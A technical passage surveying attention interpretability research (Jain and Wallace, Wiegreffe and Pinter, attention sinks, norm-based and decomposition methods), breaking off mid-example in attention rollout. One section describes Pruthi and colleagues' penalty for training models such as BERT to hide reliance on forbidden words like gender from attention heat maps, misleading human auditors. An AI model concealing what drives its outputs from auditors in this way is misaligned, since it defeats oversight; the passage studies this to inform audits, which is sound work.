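Wiegreffe and Pinter called their first objection "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive". A model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace overwrote this component's output with new weights chosen separately for every input, and they did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. People take attention as an explanation because the model learned to attend to the words it weights heavily, and overwriting the weights removes that connection. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) argue similarly in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that nobody would offer weights as an explanation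 if the model did not produce them.

This objection is stronger against the adversarial weights than against the shuffled ones. If almost any weights give the same output, the weights mattered little to that output, whether or not a trained model could have produced different ones.

The second argument, "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", is that attention provides an explanation even if other explanations exist. A classifier that combines 179 numbers into one can reach the same result in many ways, but the trained model still uses a particular set of weights. This defence is reasonable when a text contains several informative words and attention picks out one of them. It is harder to apply to "waste" and "was", because "was" does not explain why a review is negative. If a model can rely on the hidden state at "was", that state must contain information from other words, and the heat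 map does not show which.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests of whether attention can serve as an explanation for a given model and dataset. They used binary classification and nearly the same BiLSTM. The first test replaces the learned weights with equal weights for all words and retrains the model. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

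| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the two news datasets, replacing learned attention with uniform weights made almost no difference to performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped both datasets because changing unnecessary weights says little about attention in general. Dropping them removes some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, but the result also means that an attention heat map of such a classifier explains very little. Uniform weights reduced performance the most on Diabetes, which is also the dataset on which shuffling the weights had a clear effect.

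The second test measures how much attention varies across retrainings of the same model from different random starting values. Over eight runs, the weights on SST stayed close to the original model's. They varied widely for summaries of patients without diabetes, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising. But if retraining alone changes the weights this much, they are also a poor guide to what any accurate model must use.

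For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversary instead of changing the weights of one input at a time. The new model a learns to copy the predictions of the original model b while moving its attention away from b's, by minimising

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. Such models exist. On all four remaining datasets, an adversary had an average JSD of more than 0.4 from the original and about the same F1 score. At a higher λ on IMDb, the divergence reached 0.615 and the F1 score was still 0.905. The cost in changed predictions was nevertheless greater than Jain and Wallace had found when they fitted weights to each input, a method that Wiegreffe and Pinter say considerably exaggerated how easy attention is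 to manipulate.

The last test takes the attention weights from one model and uses them in another, a small feed-forward network. This network processes each word without seeing its neighbours, then combines the results using the first model's weights, which stay fixed. If the weights mark important words, the network should do well.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
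| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversarial weights did far worse than the original ones on three datasets. On Diabetes, the adversary's own F1 score had already fallen to 0.690 at this value of λ, which may explain part of the loss. The comparison is cleaner on IMDb, where the adversary classified reviews as well as the original did, yet its weights helped the small network less than uniform ones. On Anemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's many positive examples, each with few telling words, which kept the adversary's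 attention closer to the original.

These results are good evidence that ordinary training does not distribute attention arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that the weights are faithful. The small network can use only what each word conveys alone, so it benefits from weights that mark informative words. An adversarial BiLSTM may attend to "was" because its hidden state at that word contains the evidence. Its weights would then correctly show which state it used but be useless to a network that sees only the word. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the importance that this test detects as independent of the model.

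Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that adversarial attention exists for BiLSTMs on some classification tasks, and wrote that this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true, faithful account of how inputs led to an output. They also accepted that anyone who wants to know which words were responsible can sensibly require an explanation to be exclusive. But if one wants only a plausible rationale, they argued, the existence of other rationales is no objection, and people would have to judge whether the rationale is plausible.

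Later work suggests that the ease of finding alternative attention distributions depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied adversarial training to question answering and inference between sentences and did not obtain different distributions. They may still exist, since this was a failure of only one training method. The result is consistent with a finding by Vashishth and colleagues, which Bibal and colleagues describe in their survey of the debate. Changing the learned weights substantially reduces performance in translation or inference, where the model relates two texts, but does little harm in single-text classification, where attention works much like a gate that scales each state.

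### Hiding words from the map

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to rely on certain words while giving them almost no attention. Unlike the adversarial weights of 2019, these are weights that a trained model actually produces, so the first objection by Wiegreffe and Pinter does not apply. Their training method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

R = −λ log(1 − Σ_i α_i m_i)

where m_i is 1 for a word that the map should not show and 0 for any other word. The sum is the total attention on the forbidden words, and the penalty grows as it approaches 1. For models with several heads, one version averages the penalty over the heads and another penalises the head that gives the forbidden words the most attention. The second version guards against an auditor who checks each head separately.

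In each task, the researchers knew that a model needed the forbidden words to reach its full accuracy. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, with words such as "she" and "Mr." forbidden. Gender was informative because most of the surgeons were men, an imbalance the researchers had increased. In another task, they added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and forbade every word of the original review, so the permitted text contained no information about the sentiment. The table shows accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the share of attention on the forbidden words, with λ = 0.1. The BERT results are for the version that penalises the worst head.

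| Model and task | Forbidden words removed | Ordinary training | Trained to hide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3%) | 96.4 (0.08%) |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 (99.7%) | 97.1 (under 0.001%) |
| BiLSTM, sentiment | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7%) | 60.6 (0.04%) |
| BERT, sentiment | 50.4 | 90.8 (96.2%) | 90.7 (under 0.01%) |

When trained to place almost no attention on the words of a film review, BERT still classified the review correctly about 90% of the time. The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on this task, and Pruthi and colleagues suspected that it had too few parameters to classify the reviews accurately while keeping attention away from them.

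The researchers found two ways in which the smaller models still used forbidden words while giving them little attention. In a BiLSTM, information can move from a forbidden word to its neighbours before attention is applied. When the researchers set the weights of pronouns to zero after training a BiLSTM to identify gender from them, it still classified more than 99% of examples correctly. A model that applies attention directly to word vectors cannot move information between words this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned to make the pronouns' vectors longer, so that they affected the prediction despite their small weights. For BERT, the researchers blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer. The manipulation still worked, but they did not trace how.

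The method also worked in translation, where attention had seemed most interpretable. In an English-German model, attention on the aligned source words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced this attention to 1.1% and the score to 20.6, still above the 18.5 for uniform attention.

Three graduate students then looked at heat maps from occupation models, 50 examples for each type of map, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They suspected an influence in 66% of cases with ordinary attention and in none with the manipulated attention, although the models were about equally accurate and all relied on gender. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ordinary maps scored 3.00 and the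 manipulated ones 2.67. Maps from the adversarial training of Wiegreffe and Pinter scored only 1.00, because they tended to put all the attention on one uninformative word. The manipulation moved attention to words such as "medicine", which sound like good reasons. With three participants, the exact percentages mean little, but the study shows that people can find a false map convincing.

Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty during training so that the attention weights would hide what the model relied on. Their result doesn't show that this happens in ordinary training, and they left open whether attention in an ordinary model offers some insight. The result matters most for audits, because a regulator who receives an attention heat map would also need to know how the developer trained the model.

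### Why use attention at all?

By 2020, the argument was about how faithfully attention shows which words mattered. Bastings and Filippova preferred attribution methods for that purpose. They found it ironic that researchers assessed attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to be the standard, researchers could simply use them. They also cited work by Ding and colleagues in which attribution methods gave better word alignments than attention did, even for translation.

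Bibal and colleagues answer that models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be convenient if the same weights also explained the output without extra tools. They add that the debate has led researchers to develop better forms of attention. Neither point is a reason to trust an existing model's weights over an attribution.

A better reason might follow from Wiegreffe and Pinter's first argument. Attention weights are part of the computation that produces the prediction, whereas an attribution is calculated afterwards. The weights therefore correctly record how the layer combined its hidden states, but they are faithful only about that step. An attribution should be about words, and the experiments with different encoders show how much can change between the words and the hidden states.

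Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that some attribution methods give unreliable results, and they doubted that any list of scores, one for each word, could fully explain why a deep network made a prediction. But they argued that anyone who wants such a list should start with attribution methods, which are designed to produce one, rather than with attention weights.

Grimsley and colleagues, as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, made the more general objection that attention cannot provide a causal explanation. Such an explanation requires changing the cause while keeping everything else the same, and they argued that attention's connection to the output cannot be isolated from the rest of the model. If they are right, experiments that overwrite weights cannot support a causal claim for either side. However, Jain and Wallace did overwrite the weights in a trained network while leaving the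 earlier hidden states untouched. It is less clear whether results from the altered network still apply to the original, a question Wiegreffe and Pinter raised.

### Training attention to explain better

If the encoder is the problem, changing it may help. According to Bastings and Filippova, Mohankumar and colleagues noticed in 2020 that the hidden states of LSTMs (the recurrent networks that make up a BiLSTM) were very similar across words. When all the states contain nearly the same information, it makes little difference which one receives the weight. Bibal and colleagues describe how Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies, either forcing the states to be orthogonal to one another or adding a term to the training loss that rewards diversity among them. Erasing the most-attended states then changed decisions more easily, and people judged the attention maps to be better explanations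 than those from ordinary attention.

Tutek and Šnajder, also in 2020, found that all the input words had roughly the same influence on the prediction, so the attention weights had no differences to reflect. They added a constraint that tied each hidden state more closely to its own word, and the weights became more faithful. Both methods limit the mixing that a recurrent encoder would otherwise do, and their results support the diagnosis that Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, had reached by comparing encoders.

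Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a score for each word in the vocabulary. The model combines its hidden states as

c = Σ_i h_i α_i s_i

where s_i depends only on the word at position i and not on its context. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the entries. The aim was to return some information about individual words to a sum that otherwise consists of mixed states. Classification performance stayed about the same on five datasets with five encoders, including BERT.

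To test the explanations, they removed the top-ranked word from the input and counted how often the decision changed. The table shows average percentages for additive attention, used in the 2014 translation model, and dot-product attention, used in transformers.

| Ranking | Additive, original | Additive, with word scores | Dot-product, original | Dot-product, with word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
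| Attention weight | 8.4 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 8.2 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 11.8 |

The rankings that use gradients improved, while rankings by attention weight alone became slightly worse. This makes sense because the model now multiplies each state by α_i s_i. A heat map of α_i alone omits s_i, whereas the gradient with respect to α_i includes its effect. Even with the best ranking in the table, removing the word it selected changed the decision in only 14% of cases.

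Other researchers have trained attention to match the words people consider relevant. Bibal and colleagues consider this promising where an explanation must be plausible as well as faithful, and report that it often improves performance too. However, a training loss that moves attention towards those words can change the attention map without changing what the model relies on, as the penalty did in the deception experiments of Pruthi and colleagues. The survey also cites Meister and colleagues, who found that sparse attention, which concentrates the weight on fewer words, generally agreed less with other explanation methods.

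More recently, Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, started from the same gap between how much a model reads from an item and how much the item should affect the prediction. Their method, called Warrant, learns a gate g_ij for each pair of query i and item j and multiplies the usual contribution by it:

h_i = Σ_j g_ij α_ij v_j, with g_ij = λ + (1 − λ) σ(ψ(q_i, k_j)).

Here v_j is the item's value vector, ψ is a small network that scores the query and the item's key together, and λ, normally 0.05, keeps the gate from closing completely. Ordinary attention has to move any weight it takes from one item to the others, but this model can reduce the total weight because the products g_ij α_ij need not add up to one.

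In one experiment, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, was used to find passages that support the answer to a question. The average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distractors. Compared with the same model with all gates fully open, mean reciprocal rank (which is 1 when a supporting passage always comes first) rose only slightly, from 0.9111 to 0.9141. On some other tasks, the gates helped little or did slight harm. Yu and Ha present Warrant as a way to improve predictions, and better predictions are not evidence that the gates explain them. The results do suggest that a model can benefit from separating what is related to a query from what supports an answer, which a single attention weight has to combine.

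### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Most of this evidence comes from models with one attention layer, so the dispute applies only partly to transformers. The version of BERT that Pruthi and colleagues used has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Chrysostomou and Aletras also used BERT, but they took the weights for their tests from an extra attention layer added on top.

The gap between hidden states and words also exists in transformers. In the recurrent models it came from the encoder, and in a transformer each attention layer adds to it. The comparisons between encoders suggest that attention corresponds best to words when little information has been mixed between them, which in a transformer means in the early layers. The deception result applies most directly to transformers because BERT was among the models tested, and its attention weights concealed its use of the forbidden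 words better than those of the smaller models did.

The low correlations are harder to transfer, because when Neely and colleagues tested established methods on DistilBERT, the methods agreed even less with one another than with attention.

The finding that random attention weights do little harm does not carry over to self-attention. According to Bibal and colleagues, self-attention is not comparable to a gate, and changing the learned weights in networks that use it clearly reduces their performance. This answers the complaint that attention makes no difference, but it does not show that the largest weights identify the most important words. In the violation test by Liu and colleagues, raw attention in two transformers did barely better than random scores.

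The 2019 experiments also did not settle whether a transformer could reach the same prediction with entirely different attention. They replaced one set of weights, but in a transformer, a change in an early layer alters the queries and keys in every later layer. Brunner and colleagues showed mathematically that part of a transformer's attention weights may have no effect on the output, and experiments on language models have since changed attention directly. The erasure test would also need a different criterion for models that generate text. As Serrano and Smith noted, almost any change can alter the next word when there are thousands to choose from, so a changed decision means much less.

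Multiplying attention weights by their gradients has given better rankings than the weights alone in both recurrent models and transformers. This was true in most of the recurrent classifiers that Serrano and Smith tested, in the classifiers that Chrysostomou and Aletras tested, and in the transformers that Liu and colleagues tested.

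## From attention weights to what each token contributes

An attention weight sets how much of a token's value vector goes into a sum, but the token's contribution also depends on the vector itself. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this explicit by writing the output of one head as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O.

Position j adds α_ij f(x_j) to the output at position i, where x_j is the vector at position j and α_ij is its attention weight. The function f multiplies x_j by the head's value matrix, adds a learned constant b_V, and multiplies the result by the head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. A weight of 0.8 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a transformed vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. A heat map of the attention weights would show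 the first token four times as bright as the second, although the second adds a vector five times as long.

### Weights and vector lengths in BERT and in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using the length ‖α f(x)‖ instead of α, and called this norm-based analysis. They tried it on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average, enough for the two measures to differ.

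The weights and the norms differed most on the separator token, which BERT's input format places after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had found that this token receives very large attention weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions of missing words. They suspected that a head attends to the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to the head's function. The norms support this explanation. Across BERT's heads, the separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was large, which kept the contribution small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

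Words that were rarer in BERT's training data also tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues then studied cross-attention in a German-English translation model, using sentences in which human annotators had marked which words correspond. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, or the largest norm, and counted alignment errors. Because a decoder reads one word while predicting the next, a row of weights can be labelled with either word. When the model had just read "a" and was about to produce "student", early layers attended to "ein" and later layers to "Schüler". The table gives the alignment error rate in the best layer for each labelling.

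| English word assigned to the row | Attention weight | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| The word about to be produced | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Norms reduced the errors, but choosing the right label for each row reduced them more. A heat map that labels an early layer's rows with the words being produced may therefore be off by one word. The best error rate, 25.0, falls between those of two dedicated alignment programs, 28.4 and 21.0. Finding the best layer normally requires the human alignments. Picking the layer with the largest average norm gave the same 25.0 without them when rows were labeled with the word just read, but the error rate was 83.0 when the label was the word about to be produced.

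A norm doesn't capture direction, so it can't show when contributions cancel. Suppose three tokens add (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1) to a head's output. The first two cancel, leaving an output of (0, 1), but ranking the tokens by norm puts the third last. Norms also can't show whether a contribution supports the predicted class. These limits may explain why multiplying attention by the length of the value vector helped so little on transformers in Liu and colleagues' violation test.

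### Attention sinks

In language models that generate text, the counterpart to BERT's separator is the first token, which is often a start marker with no meaning of its own. Many heads give it most of their attention, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token in one model received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in layer 21.

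The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which makes the weights in each row sum to 1. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, a head must assign all of this weight even when nothing in the text is useful to it. The first token is a convenient place to put the surplus because, in a model that hides later positions, every later token can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, other tokens never update it through attention. Its vectors stay the same whatever text follows, so a head can learn to rely on them.

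Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that sinks also depend on context length, model depth and how developers pack texts together for training. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports sinks in Mamba, a state-space model that passes information along in a running state and has no softmax attention. The measurement relies on rewriting Mamba's computation as a kind of attention matrix, in which the first token's share grew with depth. If that matrix is comparable to softmax attention, the softmax can't be the only cause of sinks.

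Sinks make heat maps hard to read. If the first token holds 83% of a row, the other tokens share 17% and look almost uniformly dark. People often drop the first column and rescale the rest, which here multiplies every remaining weight by 5.9. A word with a weight of 2% then appears as 12%, although its coefficient in the head's output is still 2%. *BOS Summary* (2026) reports that in models that process images, sinks also form on patches with little information. A bright spot on a blank wall therefore need not mean that the wall affected the answer.

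Removal tests can also be misleading for sinks. If the sink's transformed vector is close to zero and we remove the sink, the softmax redistributes its 83% of the attention among the other tokens, and the head's output becomes about 5.9 times as long. The model's output may then change a great deal, giving the sink a high leave-one-out score even though it supplied almost no content. The same effect may help explain why, as Xiao and colleagues found, language models processing a continuous stream of text break down when the first few tokens are deleted from memory.

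However, some sinks may not be empty. *BOS Summary* cites a recent analysis in which the sink carries structured information about the whole input and influences the text the model generates. A norm includes the value vector, so it can distinguish a sink that adds almost nothing from one that adds something, which the weight alone can't do.

Qiu and colleagues removed the sinks by giving heads another way to contribute nothing. Their gate multiplies the head's output Y after the weighted sum:

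Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW_θ)

where X holds the vectors at the positions being updated, W_θ is learned, σ squashes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing wherever its attention goes. The first token's average share fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 it fell from 83% to 4%.

The gate also improved the models. In a 15-billion-parameter model, perplexity (lower means better text prediction) fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding the same number of parameters in extra query heads instead reduced it only to 5.95. A good language model therefore probably doesn't need sinks, and the results fit the idea that sinks serve to switch heads off.

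A heat map from a gated model is easier to read but still incomplete, because it omits the gate. If a head has a single gate value for each position, the gate scales all contributions in a row equally, so it leaves their order unchanged but changes how much that head matters compared with the others. The most effective version has a separate gate value for each entry of the output vector, which can also change the order of the contributions within a row.

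### Whether the weights are unique

The 2019 dispute was partly about classifiers that reach the same prediction with different attention weights. Brunner and colleagues proved that a similar problem exists inside a transformer head. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they showed that the weights are not identifiable for long inputs.

For each position, a head in BERT outputs a vector of d_v = 64 numbers. To give the same output, a different row of attention weights must reproduce those 64 numbers and still add up to one, which gives d_v + 1 equations. A row for n tokens has n weights, so when n is greater than d_v + 1, the weights can change in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. For a text of 128 tokens, that is at least 63 directions. The new weights must not be negative either, but softmax weights are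 always above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions is allowed. Infinitely many rows of weights therefore give exactly the same output, and later layers receive the same input from all of them.

The original weights affect how different those rows can look. Take three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 3, and a head that outputs a single number. If the weights are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the output is 2. Every mixture of (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) also gives 2, so the second token could have all of the weight or none of it. If the weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the output is 2.7, and the alternatives range only from (0, 0.3, 0.7) to (0.15, 0, 0.85). The third token has the largest weight in all of them. Brunner and colleagues note that weights close to zero restrict the alternatives in this way. Their proof shows that other heat maps exist, but if the original map is sharply peaked,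 they may all look similar to it.

They also proposed a correction, effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. All rows of weights that produce the same output have the same effective attention. In BERT, effective attention was identical to raw attention for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and increasingly different for longer ones. It also lacked raw attention's peak on the separator in the middle layers, in agreement with the norms.

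Effective weights are harder to interpret than ordinary ones. They can be negative and need not add up to one. In the example with an output of 2.7, they are (0.19, 0.39, 0.58), which is the ratio 1:2:3 of the values. Any other attention weights in that example would give the same ratio, so the effective weights no longer show which tokens the head attended to. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, modified the method so that the weights add up to one. They claimed that their version never produces negative weights, but for the same example it gives (−0.02, 0.33, 0.68).

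In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied that Brunner and colleagues' proof allows any suitable row of positive weights, whereas a head must compute its weights from queries and keys. The scores before the softmax form the matrix QKᵀ, whose rank (the maximum number of linearly independent rows) can't exceed d_k, the length of a key. Alternative weights therefore count only if a score matrix of rank at most d_k can produce them.

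To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used the method in the proof to construct 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each. Every matrix needed scores of a higher rank than the head's limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. The method therefore overstates how many alternatives a real head can produce. The original weights may still not be unique, because randomly constructed matrices almost never have a low rank and the sample could have missed alternatives that the head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still regard ordinary attention weights as prone to non-uniqueness, though less so when keys are short.

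They therefore trained models with shorter keys, and others with value vectors of length 512, the maximum input length in tokens. Neither change harmed accuracy on ten text classification datasets. On film reviews, accuracy was 80.3% for a standard model with keys of length 64, 88.4% with keys of length 1, and 87.7% with the longer value vectors. With the longer value vectors, the attention weights were unique up to about 380 tokens, not the intended 512, probably because long texts contain words with similar vectors. All these models had one layer and were trained from scratch, and keys of length 1 might work poorly in a large language model.

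Unique attention weights would remove one objection to heat maps, but they would still not measure each token's contribution, since a head can give a unique weight of 0.8 to a vector that adds nothing to its output.

### Attention compared with gradients and perturbations

For a small enough model, one can write down exactly what each type of explanation computes. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, did this for a classifier with one attention layer followed by one linear layer. With a single head, its output is

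f = Σ_t α_t s_t

where s_t is the score that the final layer gives to token t's value vector. A positive f means a positive review. The gradient of f with respect to the embedding of token t is

α_t W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ + (α_t / √d)(s_t − f) W_kᵀ q

where W_v and W_k are the value and key matrices, W_ℓ is the final layer and q is the query. The first term describes what happens when the embedding changes the token's value. The second describes what happens when it changes the token's key, and with it the attention weights. More attention to a token raises the output if the token's score is above f and lowers it if the score is below f, because the extra weight comes from the other tokens.

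LIME, which works from masked copies of the text, gives approximately

(3/2)(α_t s_t − α′_t s′_t)

where α′_t and s′_t are the weight and score of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. The following example has three words and an output of −0.2.

| Word | Attention weight α | Score s | Contribution αs | Effect of more attention, α(s − f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
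| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Third | 0.2 | −4 | −0.80 | −0.76 |

A heat map would highlight the first word, which contributes nothing, and show the third as the least important, although it determines the sign of the output. If the placeholder has a score of zero, LIME's values are one and a half times the contributions. As the last column shows, a neutral word can still have a gradient, because more attention to it would take weight away from the third word.

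The formulas also show that attention and gradients can agree for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. With one head, the first term of the gradient has the same direction for every token, and its length is proportional to α. When this term dominates, ranking tokens by gradient length almost reproduces the attention ranking, even if the highest-ranked token has a score of zero. This may partly explain why Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement when their models processed words separately. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the relation may not hold in deeper models.

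Their formula for LIME matched its actual output well on film reviews, although it assumes long documents in which no word appears twice. They conclude that gradients and perturbations capture more useful information than attention weights, mainly because both take the final layer into account. For this model, however, one can compute α_t s_t directly, without gradients or masked copies of the input. The comparison is therefore a good argument against raw weights but a weaker one against methods that combine attention with the value vectors and the output. The classifier also has no residual connections or feed-forward block, so it avoids the problem of tracing contributions through a full transformer.

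### Following contributions through the whole network

A residual connection is easy to include, because it only adds the token's old vector to the sum. Layer normalisation is harder. It first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which can be done separately for each contribution. It then divides by their standard deviation, which depends on all the contributions together. Methods usually treat the standard deviation as a constant. The contributions then add up correctly for that input, but they can't be used to predict what would happen if one token were missing.

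The feed-forward block is the main obstacle because it applies a non-linear function. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a unit that computes max(0, z). The unit's output is max(0, 1) = 1, but applying the function to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which sum to 3. Four methods published in 2022 and 2023 handle these parts of the network differently.

| Method | Parts of a layer that it splits by token | How it connects the layers | What the scores explain |
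|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | Attention, both residual connections, both normalisations | Rollout | A hidden state |
| ALTI | Attention with its residual connection and normalisation | Rollout | A hidden state |
| ALTI-Logit | Attention; feed-forward outputs remain whole | ALTI scores multiplied across layers | The score of one output token |
| DecompX | All parts, including the feed-forward block | Separate vectors for each input token | The score of one class |

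GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues, extends norm-based analysis to an encoder such as BERT. It includes the residual connection and normalisation around the feed-forward block but leaves out the block itself. They found that its scores correlated better with gradient-based scores than those of earlier attention-based methods did. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as a measure of quality.

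ALTI, by Ferrando and colleagues, addresses the problem of cancelling vectors. It compares each contribution v_j with the full output y of the attention block and scores it as

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − v_j‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The scores in a row are then divided by their total. In the earlier example with contributions of (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the first two tokens score 0 and the third receives all the credit. Ferrando and colleagues reported that ALTI was more faithful than gradient-based methods, and they later adapted it to translation models as ALTI+. Setting negative values to zero means that ALTI can't show a token working against the output, however, and its scores are the same for every class.

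ALTI-Logit makes the explanation specific to one predicted token. A language model computes the score (logit) of a possible next token w as the dot product of the last hidden state with a vector U_w. Because of the residual connections, that hidden state is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block. The logit is therefore a sum as well, and Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, summarise the result as

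logit_w = Σ_t R_t + Σ_l F_l.

R_t is what the attention blocks contribute to the logit from input token t, and F_l is what the feed-forward block in layer l contributes. The method obtains R_t by splitting each attention block's contribution among the positions it read from, then using ALTI scores to trace those positions back to the input tokens. Subtracting one logit broken down this way from another can explain why a model gave "are" a higher logit than "is". But the method doesn't trace F_l back to any token, so if the feed-forward blocks account for much of the logit, the token scores explain only the rest.

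In the original tests, ALTI-Logit did better than gradients, integrated gradients, erasure, rollout and GlobEnc. One of those tests checked whether the highest-scoring word was the subject of the verb that the model had to predict. Arras and colleagues found that this test had used the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it was the subject of a different verb. With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on a small GPT-2 model rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, compared with 0.36 for random scores. On Llama 3 models, however, it did worse than a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The test would also count a faithful explanation as wrong if the model chose the verb from some clue other than the grammatical subject.

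DecompX, a later method by Modarressi and colleagues, keeps one vector for each input token at every position instead of compressing each layer into a table of scores. It passes all of these vectors through the network, up to the final classifier. It replaces the non-linear function in the feed-forward block with a straight line through zero that gives the correct output for the actual input. In the example of 3 and −2, the line has a slope of 1, so the contributions stay at 3 and −2 and add up to the true output of 1. Modarressi and colleagues reported that DecompX outperformed gradient-based methods and earlier vector-based ones on standard faithfulness tests.

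The straight line loses information when one token suppresses another. If two tokens contribute 3 and −4, the unit's input is −1 and its output is 0. The line is then flat, so neither token receives credit, although the output would have been 3 without the second token.

All four methods also treat the attention weights as fixed. They divide up what each head collected but don't explain why it attended to those positions, so a word that redirects attention elsewhere can receive little credit for doing so. In the three-word classifier, a decomposition with fixed attention gives the first word a score of 0. But deleting that word raises the weights of the other two to 0.6 and 0.4 and lowers the output from −0.2 to −0.4, so a leave-one-out test would give it a score of 0.2.

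## Turning many layers of attention into one score per token

GlobEnc and ALTI connect layers using attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) first proposed for plain attention weights. Because of context mixing, only the first layer's weights refer to input tokens, so the last layer's weights can't be read as weights on the input words.

Abnar and Zuidema showed the problem in a small six-layer encoder they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". The model was right 96% of the time, but its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that the hidden states at that depth may all carry similar information.

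### Attention rollout

Rollout treats each attention weight as the share of a vector that comes from a position in the layer below. It averages the weights over the heads of each layer, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and halves the result so that each row still adds up to one. It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

R = ½(A_L + I) · … · ½(A₂ + I) · ½(A₁ + I)

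R_ij is the score of input token j for position i in the top layer. Take two tokens and two layers, with

A₁ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]] and A₂ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.5, 0.5]].

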